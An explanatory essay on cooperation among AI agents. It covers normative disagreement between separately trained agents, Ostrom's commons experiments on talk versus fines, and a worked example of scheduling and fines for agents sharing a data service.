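Agents can fail even if all want to cooperate and none would gain by cheating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that different companies train separately and then release into the same environment. One game in the paper has these payoffs.

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
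| **Row: B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both are on the Pareto frontier. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff chooses B, because the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent trained to help whoever is worse off chooses S, because the lower payoff is 2 rather than 1. An agent trained to maximise the product of the two payoffs prefers a coin flip that both can see, which gives Row 3 and Column 1.5 on average, a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone. If Row's company chose to maximise the total and Column's chose to help the worse off, Row plays B, Column plays S, and both get nothing.

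In the symmetric standards game, every principle that treats the two sides alike recommends a fair coin flip, so such a disagreement doesn't arise. In asymmetric games, principles of fairness can still rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial principle would choose payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. But several reasonable options may remain.

Enforcement can make this kind of disagreement worse. Some agents in these experiments cooperate according to a fixed principle and punish a partner that departs from it. In one game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They must work together to collect some of the coins. Doing so produces the highest total but benefits one agent more. A more equal rule lets the other agent sometimes take a coin alone. A partner trained to maximise the total may treat this as cheating and retaliate, even though the other agent was following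 its own idea of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one principle and adapt to their partner. These agents cooperated significantly more in the experiments, but their flexibility can be exploited. If Column will accept either outcome, Row's company can train its agent to insist on B and collect 4. If Column insists on its own principle to prevent this, it risks getting 0 against a partner that honestly holds a different one. The companies could agree on a principle before they release their agents, but each would have a reason to argue for the one that favours its own side.

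### Talk and fines in a shared resource

Experiments with people have tested the two kinds of remedy separately and together. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had people share a resource that they could overuse, like a fishing ground. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) summarises the results and those of a related experiment in which groups could choose their own fines.

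Eight people each had 25 tokens to invest in every round. A token in an outside market always earned 5 cents. Tokens in the shared resource earned more at first, but the return fell as the group put in more. The group earned the most when it put 36 tokens in the resource, but self-interested players would put in 64 at equilibrium. At 64, the group would get about 40 per cent of the largest possible gain over the outside market.

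| What participants could do | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 62% | – |
| Fine one another | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a joint plan and their own fines | 93% | – |

The groups in the first row did worse than predicted for self-interested players, and would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone. The groups that could talk met face to face, then chose in private. Afterwards they saw only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had broken an agreement but not who. In the groups with fines, each person could see what the others had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine one of them 10 to 80 cents.

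Standard theory predicts that neither talk nor fines will work in these experiments. Because the game ends after a limited number of rounds, a self-interested player has no reason to keep a promise or to pay for a fine that mostly benefits others. Talk alone did better than fines alone, which is evidence against any strict rule that a conflict needs penalties instead of communication.

The participants felt bound by their promises and scolded anonymous cheats, so the result may not carry over to AI agents that don't mind breaking their word.

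The poor result for fines alone is more likely to carry over. Participants could punish heavy users, but they had never agreed how much use was too much. Some also fined light users, apparently to get back at people they suspected of fining them. Groups with fines reached 85 per cent when they held a single discussion first. Having a plan to enforce probably helped.

The comparison between talk alone and talk with fines is imperfect because the groups that only talked met before every round, while the groups with fines met only once. In the experiment with self-chosen fines, four of six groups adopted an agreement and broke it in 4 per cent of decisions. The two groups without an agreement reached 56 per cent of the maximum. The four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so their agreements may not explain the whole difference.

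Later studies disagree about how much fines add. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also used a shared resource and found that letting participants fine each other did not raise cooperation or yield, whether or not they could make informal agreements. The agreements worked significantly better. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2021), in *Covenants before the swords*, studied groups whose members gained different amounts from cooperation. Cooperation and earnings were significantly higher when members could both talk and punish than when they could do only one. Unequal gains may explain part of the difference between the studies, since people with worse terms have more reason to break an agreement, as in Fearon's model. But the experiments also differed in other ways.

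In all three studies, talk was important in a setting that would count as a conflict under the common claim. None of them supports adding penalties and leaving people to work out the rule for themselves.

### Finding the missing part

A defender of matching can accept this evidence and apply the distinction to the parts of a problem instead of the whole. If an agent would gain by breaking a rule that everyone knows and that it expects the others to follow, the system needs a penalty or some other change in incentives. If no agent would gain by breaking such a rule, but the agents fail because they don't know or can't agree on the rule, they need a way to choose one. A designer who finds both problems needs to change the incentives and also give the agents a way to choose a rule.

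The distinction also helps a designer decide the order of remedies. Fearon's argument implies that parties need some prospect of enforcement before they will bargain seriously, while the commons experiments suggest that people need an agreed rule before they can use penalties well. A designer can satisfy both conditions by first making breaches detectable, then helping the parties agree on a rule, and finally imposing penalties for breaking it.

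In a simple example, two firms' agents share a data service that can serve only one of them at full speed. Each hour, an agent either uses the service or waits. An agent that has the service to itself gets a payoff of 4, and an agent that waits gets 0. If both use it, it slows down and each gets 1. The agents treat each hour separately, so they can't rely on future retaliation.

Using the service is the dominant action, because an agent gets 4 if it uses the service alone, 1 if both use it, and 0 if it waits. Both agents therefore use it every hour and average 1, although they would average 2 by taking turns. Announcing a schedule doesn't help on its own. During the other firm's hour, an agent still gets 1 by using the service and 0 by waiting, so it breaks the schedule.

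Now suppose the operator fines each agent 2 whenever both use the service in the same hour. A clash then gives each −1, and using the service is no longer dominant. But the agents still don't know whose hour it is. In one equilibrium the first firm's agent gets every hour, and in another the second firm's agent does, as in Chicken. In a third, each uses the service at random 80 per cent of the time. They then clash in 64 per cent of hours, and the fines take away everything they earn, so each averages 0, which is less than before the penalty.

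Raising the fine doesn't solve this. With a fine of 5, each agent uses the service half the time, and they clash in only a quarter of the hours. But the service is also idle in a quarter of the hours, and each agent still averages 0.

With the original fine, the operator can then give one firm the odd hours and the other the even hours. If each agent expects the other to use its assigned hours, it does best to wait during those hours, since a clash would give it −1 and waiting gives it 0. Each agent averages 2, and neither firm pays a fine.

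| Average payoff to each agent | No fine | Fine of 2 each for a clash |
|---|---|---|
| **No schedule** | 1 | 0, if both choose at random |
| **Alternate hours** | 1, because both ignore the schedule | 2 |

A schedule also lets the operator fine only the agent that used the service out of turn. Before the schedule, neither agent had a stronger claim to the hour, so the operator had to fine both.

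The firms may still disagree over the schedule if they value the service differently. If an hour alone with the service is worth 8 to the first firm and 4 to the second, giving the first firm every hour produces the highest total. Splitting the hours equally would give the firms hourly averages of 4 and 2. Giving the first firm one hour in three would equalize their gains, at an average of about 2.67 each. The operator could impose one of these schedules if both firms accept its authority. Otherwise, the firms have to bargain, and they may settle sooner if the initial schedule lasts a week instead of several years. The operator could still enforce a one-week schedule with its fines, because they don't depend on how long the firms expect to deal with each other.
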